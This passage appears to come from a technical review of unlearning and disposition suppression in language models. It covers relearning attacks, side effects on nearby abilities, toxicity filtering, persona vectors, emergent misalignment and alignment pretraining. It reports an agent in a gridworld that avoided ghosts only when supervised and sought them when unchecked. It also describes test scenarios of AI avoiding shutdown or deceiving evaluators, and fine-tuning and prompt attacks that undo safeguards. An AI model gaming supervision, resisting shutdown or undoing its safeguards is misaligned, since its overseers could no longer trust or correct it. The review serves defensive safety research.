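Here *g* is the gradient that raises the forget loss, and the matrix *G* measures how much retained outputs change when the weights change. Suppose two weights affect the forget loss equally, so that *g* = (1, 1), but retained outputs are 100 times as sensitive to the first. The update is then proportional to (0.01, 1), so nearly all the change goes to the second weight, which affects retained outputs less. For a large model, *G* has far too many entries to store, so McKinney and colleagues approximate it with K-FAC, which builds it from smaller matrices.

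Eight such steps lowered Zephyr 7B's WMDP score from 64.3% to 30.1% in biology and from 44.7% to 27.7% in cybersecurity, while MMLU fell from 58.4% to 57.2%. These scores are close to RMU's, but K-FADE changed the model's answers to ordinary instructions about half as much.

McKinney and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of a model unlearned with K-FADE for 200 steps, with eight sequences per step, and the model regained nearly all of its biology score. K-FADE resisted training on Wikipedia text better than RMU and ELM did, but not training on related biology papers. None of these attacks had been part of K-FADE's training.

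However, the developer can save the change that unlearning made and add it to a later version of the model:

θ_served = θ_fine-tuned + (θ_unlearned − θ_original)

This lowered the biology score again, even in models fine-tuned directly on the forget set, and it worked better with K-FADE's change than with those from RMU or ELM. The addition needs no further training, so a company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers could apply it after every job. Customers would supply data and use the result without holding the weights. A customer might still look for training data whose effect outlasts the addition, which the experiment's three datasets do not cover. Users of an open-weight model could leave the addition out, just as they could remove a detachable adapter.

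## Checking for damage to other abilities

Some of the methods that best resist relearning also weaken the model's other abilities. TAR, for example, lowered accuracy on unrelated subjects by more than ten percentage points. Unlearning tends to do the most harm in subjects close to the forgotten one. Developers usually check for damage with a broad exam like MMLU, which has few questions on those subjects.

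Suppressing one ability can damage others because their subjects overlap. Virologists and vaccine researchers, for example, rely on many of the same facts and laboratory methods. Networks also store related skills in overlapping sets of weights, so changing a weight to suppress one skill also changes the others. The damage need not follow any logical connection. *PrivUn* (2026) found that unlearning some private data also affected related data, but the effect did not follow explicit relationships such as social networks.

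### Three kinds of damage

A developer needs a different test for each kind of damage:

- General performance covers subjects unrelated to the target. Broad exams and the loss on ordinary text measure it.
- Nearby knowledge is harmless material close to the target, such as how vaccines work. Testing it takes questions written for that purpose.
- Broken output includes gibberish, empty replies and programs that stop halfway. It shows up only when the model has to write something.

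Multiple-choice exams miss broken output because the model only has to pick a letter. After Fan and colleagues used NPO to unlearn Qwen2.5-14B, the model could no longer solve any arithmetic problem in writing, yet it scored 51% on multiple-choice mathematics, close to the RMU model's 53%. In a Llama model, NPO had lowered the scores of all four answer letters to similarly low levels, and the highest-scoring tokens were nonsense. Fan and colleagues compared twelve methods and judged that RMU had the best balance between forgetting and retained ability. TAR, which builds on RMU, did much worse on written tasks.

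Less obvious faults also appear in open-ended writing. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes an unlearned model that left blanks for the user to fill in, restated prompts without answering them, contradicted itself and gave wrong dates. *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that methods that train directly on the forget text can distort a model's token probabilities even on unrelated Wikipedia passages.

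### How an average hides a local loss

Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 60% to 25%, the level of random guessing, in one of MMLU's 57 subjects. If all subjects count equally, its average drops by only 35/57, or about 0.6 points.

*Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) found a real case of this in the RMU version of Zephyr 7B. The researchers took keywords from 200 texts in the WMDP biology forget set and had a language model write harmless open-ended questions about those keywords. They discarded invalid questions and any answerable from the forget texts, which left 105. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 10.

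| Test | Original model | After RMU |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 58.5% | 57.4% |
| School science (ARC-easy) | 81.3% | 81.2% |
| Conversation (MT-Bench, out of 10) | 7.3 | 7.0 |
| Harmless questions near the target (out of 10) | 7.8 | 4.5 |

Nearly half of the answers to the nearby questions got the lowest grade, which usually meant that they were incomplete or gibberish.

Ko and colleagues then trained a model to search for more questions that the RMU model would answer badly. On the 75 they kept, the average grade fell from 7.7 to 1.0. Because the search selected questions that had already produced nonsense, this drop doesn't measure how often the model fails on ordinary questions. But it shows that a model with good exam scores can fail completely on harmless questions. One of these was how virology relates to other sciences, such as medicine and biochemistry.

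Repairing these failures was difficult. Ko and colleagues took a model unlearned with a variant of gradient ascent and fine-tuned it on the questions it had failed. Its grade on nearby questions rose from 3.5 to over 7, but it again gave harmful answers, to 10% of the forget prompts with one training loss and 90% with another. They also tried adding failed questions to the retain set and unlearning again from the start. Over three rounds, the harmful answers did not return, but the grade on nearby questions went from 6.1 to 2.4 to 4.7, and they found more failures with each new search.

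### Measuring damage by distance

In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured how far damage spreads to other topics when a model unlearns hazardous biology. They identified 584 topics in the WMDP questions and ranked 1,000 Wikipedia articles by similarity to each. For influenza B virus, the closest articles include one on influenza A, and those ranked 250 to 500 include herd immunity and DNA sequencing. Articles ranked beyond 500 are unrelated. A language model wrote five multiple-choice questions per article, producing 352,961 distinct questions.

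In a test of eight versions of Llama 3 8B, each unlearned by a different method, all lost the most accuracy near the target, and most did better farther from it. ELM's accuracy recovered smoothly with distance, while TAR and gradient difference caused large losses at every distance. ELM's pattern was nearly the same on four base models and RMU's on two, which suggests that the pattern depends mainly on the method. Nobody has checked this for the other six methods.

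Some of the loss near the target is intentional, since the closest articles cover subjects such as turning anthrax into a weapon. The test may also understate damage, because the correct answer is C for 44% of the questions. A broken model that always chooses C would score 44% rather than the 25% expected from random guessing.

Performance fell much less on questions about the closest articles than on the WMDP questions themselves. Rinberg and colleagues take this as a sign that unlearning suppresses particular wordings more than concepts. WMDP questions may also be harder to answer from general knowledge, which would produce a similar gap. Ko and colleagues found their larger losses near the target by testing written answers, so multiple choice may miss some of the damage there too.

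In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) varied the forget set instead. They made 100 sets of 50 Wikipedia passages from ten subjects and unlearned each set separately. They measured damage by the rise in perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the average loss. With gradient ascent on Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity rose 5.2-fold on the forget set, 3.8-fold on other passages about the same subject and 2.4-fold on other subjects. NPO and a third method caused far less damage but also far less forgetting. With all three methods, on both Llama and Qwen models, perplexity rose most on the forget set and least on other subjects.

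To compare forget sets fairly, Su and colleagues divide the damage by the amount of forgetting:

damage ratio = log(rise in perplexity on other text) / log(rise in perplexity on forget text)

A ratio of 0 means no damage to the other text, and 1 means as much damage as to the target. The averages above give ratios of about 0.81 within the subject and 0.54 outside it. Su and colleagues trained simple statistical models to predict this ratio before any unlearning, from features such as how similar the two texts are in meaning and vocabulary. With gradient ascent on Llama, the predictions explained 57% to 71% of the variation in the ratio on a subject left out of the statistical models' training data. Such predictions could help a developer choose between forget sets, but the developer would still have to test the finished model.

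Unlearning can also make a model worse at learning new things. Li, Tao and colleagues made a 3-billion-parameter Llama model forget facts about real people using four methods, including KLUE, which targets neurons associated with the unwanted facts. All four methods brought the model's score on those facts to zero. The researchers then trained each version to sort news articles by topic.

| Method | Facts to keep | General tests | News sorting, after training |
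|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 89.2% | 57.4% | 86.7% |
| Gradient difference | 81.0% | 55.8% | 80.9% |
| RMU | 77.8% | 56.3% | 78.1% |
| KLUE | 81.7% | 56.7% | 80.1% |
| NPO | 56.3% | 52.6% | 82.3% |

NPO did the most damage to retained facts but the least to learning. Scores on the general tests fell by only one to five points, even where accuracy on retained facts had fallen by a third.

A model that learns poorly can also look tamper-resistant. In a test with invented authors, one version of the defence by Li, Tao and colleagues cut the recovery of forgotten facts from 45% to 26%, but also lowered the news score from 82% to 76%. Its training had penalised every change that fine-tuning made to retained answers, including useful ones. The researchers corrected this by comparing the defended model with an undefended copy given the same update, and choosing the checkpoint that learned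 best. The news score rose to 85%, and recovery was 25%.

### How the training text affects removal

The wording of the training text also affects how much other knowledge a model loses during unlearning. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) fine-tuned models on the same facts about fictional people, written in different ways. They then tried to remove some of the facts, using gradient ascent and a method that subtracts the weight change produced by training on the text to be forgotten. They scored each attempt by how much of the knowledge meant to be kept survived as the target knowledge disappeared. A score of 0.5 means the model lost both at the same rate.

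When each training text contained a single fact, scores were generally around 0.6 or higher. When paragraphs mixed facts to forget with facts to keep, nearly all scores fell to about 0.5, meaning the unlearning was completely unselective. Putting each fact in its own sentence helped, as did forgetting whole paragraphs at once. Training on several paraphrases of the target facts made them harder to remove, while paraphrasing the retained facts made removal cleaner. Paraphrasing both sets of facts improved the result overall.

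Scientific papers mix hazardous details with ordinary biology, so the same problem may arise there. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* found that, for some papers but not others, unlearning one set of claims damaged knowledge of another set. The pattern was similar for every algorithm tested, which suggests that the cause lies in the papers. However, Wu and colleagues used only invented facts that the models had learned in fine-tuning, so they could not test whether the wording of a pretraining corpus has the same effect.

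### Removing Perl and keeping Python

A skill such as programming can fail more abruptly than recall of facts. Proud and Fram tried to remove the Perl programming language from Qwen3-8B while preserving Python and Bash, a language for operating-system commands. They ran every program against a set of tests, because a damaged model can write plausible code that does not work. Besides their 10-point limit on the drop in each neighbouring language, they required the loss on general text to rise by less than 0.05. They expressed the damage to Perl as

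Perl loss = 1 − (current pass rate / original pass rate)

In the most closely measured run, RMU was applied to all 36 layers. The model wrote four programs for each of 33 Perl problems, and 93.9% of the programs worked before the edit. Performance declined slowly at first, but between training steps 367 and 373 the number of working programs fell from 60 of 132 (45.5%) to 15 (11.4%). A developer who tested the model every 50 steps could have missed the whole drop.

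Representation noising was even more abrupt. In each of eight runs, a single step raised the Perl loss from 0.55–0.64 to 0.76–0.93. Later checkpoints exceeded the limit on Bash, where the pass rate had fallen by 20 to 25 points.

Running programs is slow, so a developer might prefer to track the probability the model assigns to the tokens of correct programs. Proud and Fram found this a poor warning of damage. They looked at 20 runs at the point where those tokens had become 20% to 22% less likely on average. By then, representation noising had destroyed at least three quarters of the model's Perl performance, while NPO had done little harm. RMU runs reached that point between steps 235 and 333.

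Editing fewer layers gave Proud and Fram more control. In early trials, a model edited only at layer 6 got worse gradually, and its failed programs still looked like Perl. Edits to three spread-out layers or to all 36 led straight to truncated or empty replies. They then did five runs for each of six choices of layers. They counted a run as a clean stop if some checkpoint had a Perl loss of at least 0.56 and passed every check for damage and truncated output. The single-layer edit produced a clean stop in all five runs, while each wider edit did so in at most two. Facts about film directors were easier to remove cleanly, with at least two clean stops for every choice of layers.

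The standard for a clean stop was modest, because a model that began at 94% could meet it while still solving about 41% of the problems. The suppression was also fragile, since fine-tuning on eight examples restored at least half of the lost performance in all five single-layer models.

Proud and Fram also chose the Perl checkpoints after the runs had finished. When they instead used a recognition test to decide when to stop all-layer RMU during training, three of five runs broke the Bash limit before reaching the Perl target. They then added Bash to the retain set alongside Python, and all five new runs broke the Bash limit before reaching the target. They did the two groups of runs separately, so comparing them does not show what effect adding Bash had.

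The single-layer edit was chosen in hindsight. Changing the number of edited layers also changed their position and the strength of the edit, so the number of layers alone may not explain the difference. The sudden collapse at step 367 comes from one run. All of these experiments used harmless stand-ins for dangerous capabilities, in models of at most 8 billion parameters.

### Setting limits and choosing where to stop

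These results suggest the following procedure for a developer who wants to suppress virology:

1. Choose abilities at several distances from the target, such as immunology, general biology, chemistry, arithmetic, programming and following instructions. Require written answers, run any code, and count broken replies separately from wrong ones. Write new questions near the target after each unlearning run, since a repair can cause failures elsewhere.

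2. Set a limit for each ability before training, and make sure the test is large enough to enforce it. If two models each score about *p* on *n* separate questions, chance alone can produce a difference of up to roughly

 1.96 · √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

If the original and modified models each answer about 80% of questions correctly, the 95% margin of error for the difference in their accuracy is about 11 points with 100 separate questions per model and 3.5 points with 1,000. A 100-question test therefore cannot reliably show whether accuracy has dropped by less than 10 points. Asking both models the same questions usually reduces the margin of error. A checkpoint should pass only if the measured drop plus the margin of error is within the allowed limit.

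3. Save the model often and test the real task at each checkpoint. If performance drops sharply between two checkpoints, go back to the earlier one and save at every step. Repeat the run with several random seeds, because the right step in one run may be far too late in another.

4. Choose the checkpoint with one set of questions and confirm it with another. Otherwise, the developer may pick one that did well by luck.

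5. Alongside the recovery test, fine-tune a copy of the chosen model on an unrelated new task to check that it can still learn. If no checkpoint meets the suppression target within every limit, change the method or the forget set and keep the limits as they were.

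## Suppressing dispositions instead of knowledge

A disposition such as toxicity, deceit or flattery is a tendency to use general abilities in a particular way. A model that has never read about a virus cannot describe it, but it needs no special knowledge to insult, deceive or flatter. Flattery uses the same vocabulary and the same sense of what a user wants as honest praise. To deceive someone, a model needs some idea of what that person believes, which it also needs to clear up a misunderstanding. A developer cannot delete these general abilities without ruining the model.

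A model should still be able to produce the behaviour being suppressed. If it could not produce an insult, it could not write a villain's lines or explain to a moderator why a comment is abusive. A more workable standard is that the behaviour becomes rare, even in situations that training did not cover, and that later training does not bring it back faster than a model that never had it would learn it. Jain and colleagues tested the second condition on a disposition to end stories with a twist, and the habit came back faster than the control model learned it.

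Making a behaviour rare in ordinary use is much easier than meeting that standard. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) found that further pretraining made models less likely to write toxic text unprompted, but that prompts could still cause them to write it.

### Filtering toxic text

The obvious remedy is to keep toxic text out of the training data. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) tested this with 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on versions of C4, a large collection of web pages, that a classifier had filtered at different toxicity thresholds. The table gives average relative changes from a model trained on the full dataset.

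| Training text | Share kept | Toxicity of output | Ability to recognise toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light filter | 95% | −9% | −0.9% |
| Medium filter | 86% | −24% | −1.6% |
| Strict filter | 61% | −52% | −5.2% |
| Least toxic pages removed | 92% | +16% | +1.4% |

Filtering reduced toxic output far more than it reduced the model's ability to recognise toxic text. The loss was larger than average on the hardest recognition test, a set of hate speech written to fool classifiers, where the strict filter lowered the score from 84.2 to 75.6. The strict filter also made the model slightly worse at answering questions on unrelated subjects. This may be partly because it had less text to train on, although removing the least toxic pages improved question answering. According to the survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023), toxicity filters also tend to marginalise dialects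 and text that mentions minority groups.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, went further and deliberately added toxic text. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of C4 plus posts from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse. The posts made up 0% to 25% of the total. During generation, they steered the models by finding the direction in each attention head's output that best separates toxic from harmless text, then shifting the outputs of the 30 most useful heads away from toxicity. The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% toxic text. Toxicity runs from 0 to 100, and a higher loss means worse predictions of ordinary text.

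| Steering | Toxicity, clean model | Toxicity, 10% toxic text | Loss, clean model | Loss, 10% toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the toxic text made the model worse. With weak steering, the same model was less toxic than the clean model under strong steering and lost much less general ability. The 2.6 in the last row is less impressive because the strong steering considerably damaged the model's predictions. Above 10% toxic text, toxicity under steering rose again.

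Li, Chen and colleagues attribute the effect to how a model stores rare concepts. A network has to represent more concepts than an activation has numbers, so their directions overlap, and rare concepts tend to overlap more. Suppose the direction for toxicity has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the direction for a common, harmless concept. Moving an activation 5 units away from toxicity then also moves it 4 units along the harmless concept's direction. If more toxic text in training lowers the similarity to 0.2, the side effect is only 1 unit. In a tiny artificial model, the overlap fell as the rare material became more common. In the language models, linear classifiers recognised toxicity from the attention heads' outputs about one percentage point better after training on 25% toxic text.

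The benefit also appeared with DPO, a preference-training method that changes the model's weights. After DPO, toxicity was 38.9 in the clean model and 27.5 in the model trained on 10% toxic text. After ordinary fine-tuning, the scores were much closer, at 39.3 and 37.6. Strong steering reduced the success rate of an automated jailbreak search to 46% in the clean model and 38.5% in the other, but with 200 prompts, chance could explain that gap. The models were small, and those trained on toxic text had also seen more text overall.

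Developers can rewrite toxic text instead of deleting it or leaving it as it is. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, rewrote harmful web pages to explain why the content is harmful, and turned the worst into examples of refusal. Among the 1.7-billion-parameter models they compared, those trained only on safe text were the least safe under ordinary sampling. These models were more likely to continue a harmful prompt than models that had also trained on the rewritten pages. The experiment does not show whether unedited harmful text would have helped.

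### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

These results also suggest a problem for knowledge filtering, since a model that knows no medicine might be unable to tell which questions to decline. Rathi and Radford tested this by fine-tuning their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to decline common health questions and answer general ones, then asking them new questions of both kinds.

The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but did not refuse general questions notably more often. The model trained with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model did not learn to distinguish the two kinds of question well, and refused general questions almost as often as health questions.

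Rathi and Radford argue that this does not contradict the toxicity studies, because the two tasks differ. To refuse medical questions, a filtered model only has to distinguish words it has trained on from words it has not. Toxic text mostly uses familiar words, so recognising it means judging how someone is using them, and a model needs examples to learn that. As support, they report that their filtered models could recognise medical text but not its subfields.

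The differences between the filters fit this explanation, since token removal separates familiar from unfamiliar words most sharply. But Rathi and Radford did not test the explanation directly. If it is right, it also limits later refusal training, because a model equally unfamiliar with a whole field can refuse all questions about it but cannot easily answer those on one part and refuse those on another.

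### An unlearning objective for toxicity

The same difference affects unlearning in finished models. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, first applied an objective designed for hazardous knowledge, a variant of RMU, to toxicity. It reduced toxic output by only 2% to 3%. They then wrote a separate objective. At each of nine layers, they trained a linear classifier to recognise toxic text and used its weights as that layer's toxicity direction *d*. The forget loss is

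L_forget = average over layers of (*h* · *d*)²

which is zero when the activation *h* has no component along *d*. They needed a direction for each layer because the directions at different layers mostly had cosine similarities below 0.5. This objective reduced toxicity by 6% to 24% in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with a limited loss on MMLU.

The comparison supports Atil and colleagues' claim that one objective does not suit every target, but it does not show why. The new objective differs from the old one in its direction and in the number of layers it edits. Editing only one or two layers had little effect on toxicity, so the number of layers may explain much of the gain. The knowledge objective was also unreliable for removing knowledge. On Llama 3.1 8B, it scored zero on a combined measure of forgetting and general ability, which means MMLU accuracy had fallen to about chance.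 Atil and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning brings the toxicity back.

### Persona vectors

A developer can look for other traits in the same way, as directions in the activations. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced a general recipe in 2025 under the name persona vectors, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. It starts from a description of the trait in plain language. For flattery, *Steering at the Source* (2026) uses a model that puts user satisfaction first through praise and agreement. The developer prompts the model both to show the trait and to suppress it, records the activations, and subtracts one average from the other:

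*v* = average *h* with the trait − average *h* without it

*h*′ = *h* + α · *v*

The second line applies the vector at every token. If flattering replies have an average activation of (4, 2) and plain ones (1, 2), then *v* is (3, 0), and α = −1 moves (4, 2) to (1, 2). The same vector can screen training data by identifying examples that would push the model towards the trait, including some that ordinary content filters miss.

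Steering has a fairly regular effect on how a model describes its personality. *PERSONA* (2026) varied the steering coefficient α between −1 and 2 and gave the model a personality questionnaire at each value. For most traits, the correlation between the scores and α was above 0.9. However, the model's behavior in a long task may differ from its self-description.

A vector extracted in one language may also fit other languages poorly. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) extracted vectors for the ordinary assistant character in many languages. Their cosine similarity with the English vector averaged 0.92 for languages with plenty of training text, but 0.71 for those with little. If harmful traits vary in the same way, suppressing one along its English direction may leave part of it in place in other languages.

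### Stopping a trait from spreading during fine-tuning

Persona vectors drew attention partly because of emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in general. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reviews experiments in which adding a persona direction to the activations produced this general misbehaviour and subtracting the direction suppressed it.

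Users of an open-weight model could skip that subtraction. Three methods act during fine-tuning instead. Preventative steering applies the persona vector while the model trains, to keep the weights from shifting towards the trait. Concept ablation fine-tuning, from Casademunt and colleagues, deletes chosen directions from the activations during training, so the model has to learn its task without them. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) penalises the growth of particular features.

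Ustaomeroglu and Qu fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,900 examples of bad financial advice. Its rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 0% to 40%. With a sparse autoencoder, they looked for features that had changed, and kept 20 that passed two tests: pushing the feature one way made the original model misbehave, and pushing it the other way improved the misaligned one. They then repeated the fine-tuning with an added penalty. For a feature that grows with misalignment, it is

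penalty = max(0, *z* − *z*_original)²

where *z* is the feature's strength. A feature that had a strength of 2 in the original model and reaches 5 during training adds 9 to the penalty. If it falls to 1, it adds nothing.

A moderate penalty lowered the misaligned answers from 40% to 21%. A very strong one lowered them to 2.8%, but 12% of the answers were incoherent. The penalty worked better when the layers after the penalised one were frozen, lowering misaligned answers from 38% to 3% with almost no extra incoherence. The 20 features also worked for fine-tuning on other subjects. Across six kinds of bad advice and vulnerable code, the penalty reduced misaligned answers by 93% on average and barely affected performance on the training task.

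At comparable task performance, the penalty suppressed misalignment better than preventative steering and three other methods, but the comparison did not include concept ablation. Penalising random features had little or no effect. The success is narrower than a reader might infer from the 93% figure, because the model still gave the bad advice it was trained to give, and the method only kept the disposition from spreading beyond that subject.

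### Separating behaviours with few labels

These methods depend on finding the right direction or feature first. Gradient routing instead needs labelled examples of the behaviour. Cloud and colleagues tried it on a reinforcement learning agent that moves around a grid of 25 squares. An episode ends when the agent reaches either a diamond, which its trainers want, or a ghost, which they do not. Both behaviours use the same navigation skill and differ only in the goal.

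The trainers can check only some episodes to see which square the agent reached. The agent can see in advance which squares they will check, so it could learn to behave well only when checked. Its network has a diamond expert module, a ghost expert module and a gate that blends their outputs. When a checked episode ends at a diamond, only the diamond expert learns from it, and the gate learns to favour that expert. Checked episodes that end at a ghost train the ghost expert in the same way. Unchecked episodes update the whole network. After training, the trainers use only the diamond expert.

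This worked to some extent even when the trainers could check only 1% of squares. At 5%, the diamond expert did about as well as agents trained by the comparison methods with six times as much checking. One of those methods rewarded the agent for finishing and penalised it when a check showed that it had reached a ghost. That agent learned to avoid ghosts when supervised and to seek out nearby ones when unsupervised. Another method used only checked episodes for training, and its agent never learned the task properly.

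This setting suits routing because each expert receives the full state of the grid and can learn to navigate by itself, so the diamond expert still works without the other. Cloud and colleagues note that their approach needs the remaining network to behave coherently, which is not generally guaranteed. In a language model, honest and deceptive answers rely on many of the same mechanisms.

### Pretraining text about AI systems

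A language model may also pick up a disposition from descriptions of how AI systems behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI. For one model, they filtered out most of this text, removing about 9% of the pretraining documents. For two others, they kept it and added synthetic stories, articles and papers, about 1% of the tokens, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems acted well in the documents added for one model and badly in those added for the other.

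The models were tested on 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown or deceiving an evaluator. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in the first column but not those in the second.

| Text about AI | Misaligned choices, covered scenarios | Misaligned choices, new scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered out | 31% | 22% |
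| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than deleting text, and the effect carried over to new scenarios. This resembles the toxicity results. Many of the good examples describe an AI considering the bad action and rejecting it, so the model also learns what to avoid. However, choosing at random would give 50%, so the rates of 45% and 51% may partly reflect models too weak to follow the scenarios. The models were also too weak for realistic tasks in which they could act, so the test only measures which action they pick in a written scenario.

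Average scores on seven general tests fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points, although school science scores fell by 11 points when the good examples were included throughout pretraining. A developer can also add the examples late. With a final stage of 1 billion tokens, half of them synthetic, the model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time after assistant training, close to the 13.2% from adding examples throughout.

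### What later training brings back

Evidence on whether good dispositions survive later training is mixed. Tice and colleagues found that they lasted through about 4 billion tokens of assistant training and a round of preference training. When then prompted to give helpful, honest and harmless answers, the model trained on good examples made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on unfiltered data. But the good examples did not prevent emergent misalignment when the team fine-tuned the models on narrowly harmful data. After Sam and colleagues fine-tuned their models on school mathematics, the models that had started on rewritten text 20% of the way through pretraining were still among the safest under ordinary sampling. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites earlier work in which further fine-tuning quickly erased behaviour learned in fine-tuning,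 while behaviour learned in pretraining lasted much better.

Training that pushes against the disposition is a harder test. The penalty in *BLOCK-EM* worked for one pass over the data, but when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misaligned answers gradually returned, even with strong penalties. Freezing the later layers did not prevent this. When they repeated their search on the misaligned model, they found new features at the same layer that could also control the behaviour, so training had apparently bypassed the original 20 features. Penalising both sets kept misalignment lower.

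*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that early stopping usually avoided emergent misalignment while keeping over 90% of task performance. The exception was bad medical advice, where misalignment appeared early and grew as the model learned the task. Testers should also check traits separately, since only 5 of the 15 affected cases showed both misalignment and a loss of truthfulness.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found the most fragile case in a much larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion parameters. They trained it on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter for choosing trading ships, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter also maximised profit. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that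 favoured profit cut this to 13%. A model trained towards profit was less fragile, and its rate of choosing profit fell from 92% to 46% after the opposite change.

The setting is artificial, and the hostile training was much shorter than the thousands of steps that O'Brien and colleagues used against filtered knowledge. Nobody has yet run an attack of that length on a suppressed disposition and compared the result with a model that never had the disposition. In the charter experiment, interviews with the model would not have revealed the change, because after the 164 examples it still described the charter accurately and claimed to prefer rules to profit about as often as before.

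## Choosing and combining methods

The table compares the main methods for suppressing knowledge. Each row names the study that ran the recovery test, and the last column gives the size of the largest model in the main published experiments.

| Method and recovery study | When it acts | Labels needed | Extra compute | Recovery training and result | Side effects | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
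| Document filtering, O'Brien and colleagues | Before pretraining | Every document | 0.83% of training | 305 million tokens; still below the unfiltered model | Up to 1.8 points on MMLU; loses much harmless text | 6.9 billion |
| Token removal, Rathi and Radford | Before pretraining | Every token | A small classifier run over the corpus | Recovered, with 13 times RMU's tokens | Small loss in biology | 1.8 billion |
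| Selective Gradient Masking, Shilov and colleagues | During pretraining | Confident cases only | 5% to 6% of training | Recovered after 92 million tokens | Some loss in related subjects | 254 million |
| GRAM, Roland and colleagues | During pretraining | Text on each subject; gaps allowed | Little or none | 0.5 million tokens, repeated; held about as well as filtering | Slight general loss | 5 billion |
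| UNDO, Lee and colleagues | After training | A small forget set | 60% to 80% of retraining | 500 steps; held about as well as filtering | Needs a long repair | 300 million at full strength |
| TAR, Tamirisa and colleagues | After training | Forget and retain sets | 750 rounds of 64 simulated attack steps | Held in most 500-step attacks | 10.6 points on unrelated subjects | 8 billion |
| RMU, Fan and colleagues | After training | Forget and retain sets | Short fine-tuning | Undone within 100 steps | Gibberish on some harmless questions near the target | 47 billion |
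| NPO, Fan and colleagues | After training | Forget and retain sets | Short fine-tuning | Mostly undone within 100 steps | Written arithmetic fails | 14 billion |
| ELM, McKinney and colleagues | After training | Forget and retain sets | Short LoRA training | Weaker than K-FADE against Wikipedia text | About 2 points on MMLU | 32 billion |
| Circuit breaking, O'Brien and colleagues | After training | Forget and retain sets | Short LoRA training | Undone early in a 305-million-token run | Minor | 8 billion |

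The recovery results cannot be used to rank the methods, because they vary widely even for document filtering alone. Glarou and Jaggi's billion-parameter model caught up after 0.10 million tokens, while O'Brien and colleagues' models had not caught up after 305 million. The two studies used different targets and training settings. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers measure an attack's size in tokens, steps, compute or human effort, and that its success also depends on settings such as the learning rate.

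Comparisons within one study are safer, because the researchers attack every model in the same way. Three studies, which covered different subjects and model sizes, attacked both models trained on filtered data and models whose capabilities were suppressed after training. Undoing the filtering took 1.5 to 13 times as much text as undoing the later suppression in Rathi and Radford's experiments, about seven times as much in those of Shilov and colleagues, and more than ten times as much in those of O'Brien and colleagues.

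None of these comparisons includes TAR. O'Brien and colleagues left it out, partly because it takes a lot of compute and is delicate to run.

### Information supplied in the prompt

A model that lacks a piece of knowledge can still use it if a user puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with an open-book exam. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions from 1,000 abstracts of the WMDP forget papers. They asked for questions that an expert could answer from memory and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but easy after reading it. The models answered the questions with and without the abstracts.

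When given the abstracts, the filtered models and the unfiltered model all did well. Filtering had kept the filtered models from learning facts about dangerous biology, but they could still find an answer in a passage, a general ability that no developer would want to remove. With circuit breaking added, the filtered models failed to pick the right answer even when the abstract contained it, presumably because circuit breaking disrupts the activations for hazardous text wherever that text comes from.

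O'Brien and colleagues then combined the two attacks by fine-tuning the models and giving them the abstracts. Every defence failed, including filtering with circuit breaking. This was expected from the earlier results, since fine-tuning quickly undoes circuit breaking and filtering did not protect against supplied text.

O'Brien and colleagues add that such attacks probably give attackers little extra help, because someone with a search tool could use it without the model. This argument is strongest for questions like those in the exam, where each answer is in a single abstract. Someone attempting a real project would also have to find the right papers, decide which to trust and work out how they fit together, and a model could help with all three.

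Filtering may still hinder a model that can search the web. Casper and colleagues note that human experts are better than non-experts at finding answers in their field, and they think the same may be true of models. To their knowledge, nobody had tested this directly in large models. They also regard building a tamper-resistant defence against supplied text as an unsolved problem.

### Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model

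In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, adding circuit breaking to filtered models also made them more resistant to attacks that put solved examples in the prompt or disturb the activations. The combination did about as well as filtering alone on the other tests, and any improvement in resistance to fine-tuning was slight.

The added protection therefore applies mainly when people use the model as released. If someone fine-tunes it, even on Wikipedia articles, only the filter's protection may remain. Circuit breaking could also hinder legitimate work. A model that cannot answer questions about a virology paper in its prompt would be of little use to a biosafety officer reviewing it.

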